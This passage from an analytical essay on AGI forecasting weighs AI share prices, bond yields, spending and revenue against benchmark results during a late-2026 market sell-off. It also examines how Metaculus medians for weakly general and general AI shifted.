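| AI share prices | Expected profits, adjusted for interest and risk | High if the companies keep the gains, otherwise possibly low | Dependent on ordinary demand for AI | Competition, politics and forced selling | Which companies will profit? |
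| Investor sentiment | Optimism about investments | Optimism spreads beyond AI specialists | Optimism rises and falls with profits | Surveys that ask about shares instead of AI | Will it be easy to raise money? |
| Capital expenditure | Expected demand for computing power | Growth continues beyond what current products justify | Growth slows once ordinary demand is met | Fear of falling behind rivals | How much computing power will laboratories soon have? |
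| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Customers pay AI to do whole jobs | Growth levels off once useful tools have spread | Price cuts and limited computing power | Do customers find the models useful? |
| Competitive behaviour | How companies respond to one another | Companies accept large losses to slow down | Restraint follows incidents or costs little | Copying and publicity | What risks do managers take seriously? |

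Which row matters most depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and workforce policy on visible economic effects, such as lost jobs and higher productivity. A government could prepare too late for AI-assisted cyberattacks if it waited for revenue figures, but retraining millions of workers because of a benchmark score might be many years premature.

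### The autumn of 2026

Suppose that at the start of September 2026 a forecaster gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Over the next three months, models set record scores, AI shares fell, bond prices rose and the largest companies kept spending.

By 20 November the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 10% in a week and 18.4% from its high on 6 October. Richter (2026), in *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*, reports that almost everything except Treasuries fell that week. A rush to raise cash explains why gold fell too, whereas doubts about AGI don't.

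NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes the fall in shares mainly to interest rates, the midterm elections and the turmoil at Nvidia. These causes explain the fall without a technical obstacle at a leading laboratory, though someone who heard only that AI shares had plunged might suspect one.

Bond prices rose as shares fell. The yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 5.365% on 7 October (Waters, 2026, *The AI Collapse Is Here*) to 4.82% on 25 November (The Irish Times). Lower yields could mean that investors expected AGI later, but the study of model releases found that yields fell around good news about AI.

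Other explanations have nothing to do with AGI. The Straits Times describes some investors looking for safety and others buying bonds to close bets that prices would fall. It also reports that companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, up 29% from a year earlier. Treasuries would face less competition, it adds, if AI companies borrowed less.

These figures are also for ordinary yields. The ten-year real yield, which matters more for AGI, rose in the first half of November. Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026) reports that the ordinary yield was back at 5.053% by 1 December, citing strong economic figures and weaker demand for safe assets as shares recovered. A forecaster should therefore give the rise in bond prices a likelihood ratio of about 1.

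The largest companies had barely changed their spending plans. On 1 December, a media report about OpenAI's ambitious revenue and investment plans supported AI shares, according to trend's *US-Börsen* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's growth plans were intact despite new American export controls, The Business Times reported. This suggests that managers hadn't lost confidence, though signed contracts make spending slow to react to bad news.

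The next table shows a possible update under each approach. The likelihood ratios are invented, and a dash means the forecaster ignores that evidence.

| | Defer to markets | Rely on capability tests | Combine both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record scores | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Fall in AI shares by 20 November | 0.7 | – | 0.97 |
| Rise in bond prices | 1 | – | 1 |
| High spending plans | 1 | – | 1 |
| Forecast after the news, from 25% | 19% | 30% | 30% |
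| Forecast after possible delays | 19% | 30% | 28% |

The forecaster who defers to markets ignores the record scores because she assumes share prices already reflect them. Her forecast falls to 19%. By 1 December the Nasdaq was only about 10.5% below its October high, so on the same scale her forecast would have risen to about 22%. No known AI result explains that recovery, and her forecast would partly have tracked whether investors trusted Nvidia's management.

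The forecaster who relies on capability tests raises her forecast to 30% because the gains were larger than she expected. Someone who already expected gains of this size would use a ratio closer to 1 and stay near 25%. The first forecaster ignores the market, so she isn't misled by Nvidia's troubles, but she also overlooks that a shortage of money or data centres could slow the technology down.

A forecaster who combines both kinds of evidence starts with the benchmark scores, then estimates how likely the fall in shares was, given the elections, interest rates and Nvidia's crisis. She might say 60% if AGI will arrive by 2032 and 62% if it won't. The ratio is 0.97, so the fall barely changes her forecast. If she follows Anthropic's accounts, she has already counted its slower revenue growth and shouldn't count it again here.

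She then considers separately whether the same events will reduce the computing power available later. Suppose construction pauses prevent the 30% of American data-centre additions in 2028 that UBS considered at risk. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise have tripled that year, with all of the growth in the United States, it would instead reach 2.4 times its starting level, a delay of about two and a half months.

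If AGI were delayed by the same amount, her forecast would drop by about one percentage point. A 10% chance that investors cut funding enough to delay AGI by a year would lower it by another half point, to about 28%. Such a cut looked unlikely at the start of December. Amazon's share price rose when it said it wanted to raise $13 billion by selling notes that investors can convert into shares.

Most of this forecaster's update therefore comes from the scores, and the sell-off matters more for its possible effect on computing power than as evidence of investors' beliefs. That result depends partly on the numbers she chose. If several laboratories had reported failed training runs that autumn, she would have needed a much lower ratio for the technical news, but the fall in shares would still have added little.

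### How other forecasters' dates moved

Forecasters on Metaculus seem at first to have reacted to improving AI by expecting it later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date when someone will have developed, tested and publicly announced such a system. Metaculus showed these medians for it and for the harder question that Andrews and Farboodi used, about the first general AI system:

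| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, while benchmark scores were rising quickly. A fall in AI shares probably does not explain most of this change, since in Richter's figures Micron, Broadcom and other chip makers reached their highest prices in June 2026.

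The median moved later partly because time passed. In August 2025 the forecasters put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026, and a good deal more on the rest of that year. No system had qualified by July, so they had to rule out the dates that had passed, which moves the median later even if nothing else changes. A rough calculation from the August quartiles suggests that this alone would have moved it to about the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so the forecasters may have become more optimistic about progress even though their median moved later.

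This calculation assumes that everyone keeps their forecast up to date, and evidently not everyone does. On 26 October 2026 the site still showed a 25% chance for dates before 23 September. Some of those forecasters may have thought that an existing model already met the requirements, but others had probably not revised their forecasts for months.

The requirements are another reason the median might not move after record scores. According to The Decoder, a single system must solve the maths section of an American college entrance test from an image, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain how it works. A better score on research mathematics doesn't make anyone more likely to test a model on an old video game, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do so. One trader in the play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*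 bet against it because of the game and the single-system requirement.

The question's median can also be unstable. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 then passed without a system that settled the question.

Between July and October 2026 both medians moved earlier, by almost a year for weakly general AI and about two years for the first general AI system. In those months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and models set records on several benchmarks. AI shares had been falling for almost three weeks by 26 October, though the worst of the sell-off was still to come. The forecasters seem to have paid more attention to the models than to the shares, while fund managers became more worried about spending and reduced their technology holdings. Both groups could be right, because they were answering different questions.

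Metaculus forecasters also became less uncertain about when weakly general AI will arrive. In August 2025 they gave it a 75% chance of arriving by June 2030. By October 2026 that date had moved up to November 2029, even though their median was four and a half months later. But someone who has already shortened her timeline because of Astra's scores shouldn't shorten it again because the forecasters did the same.
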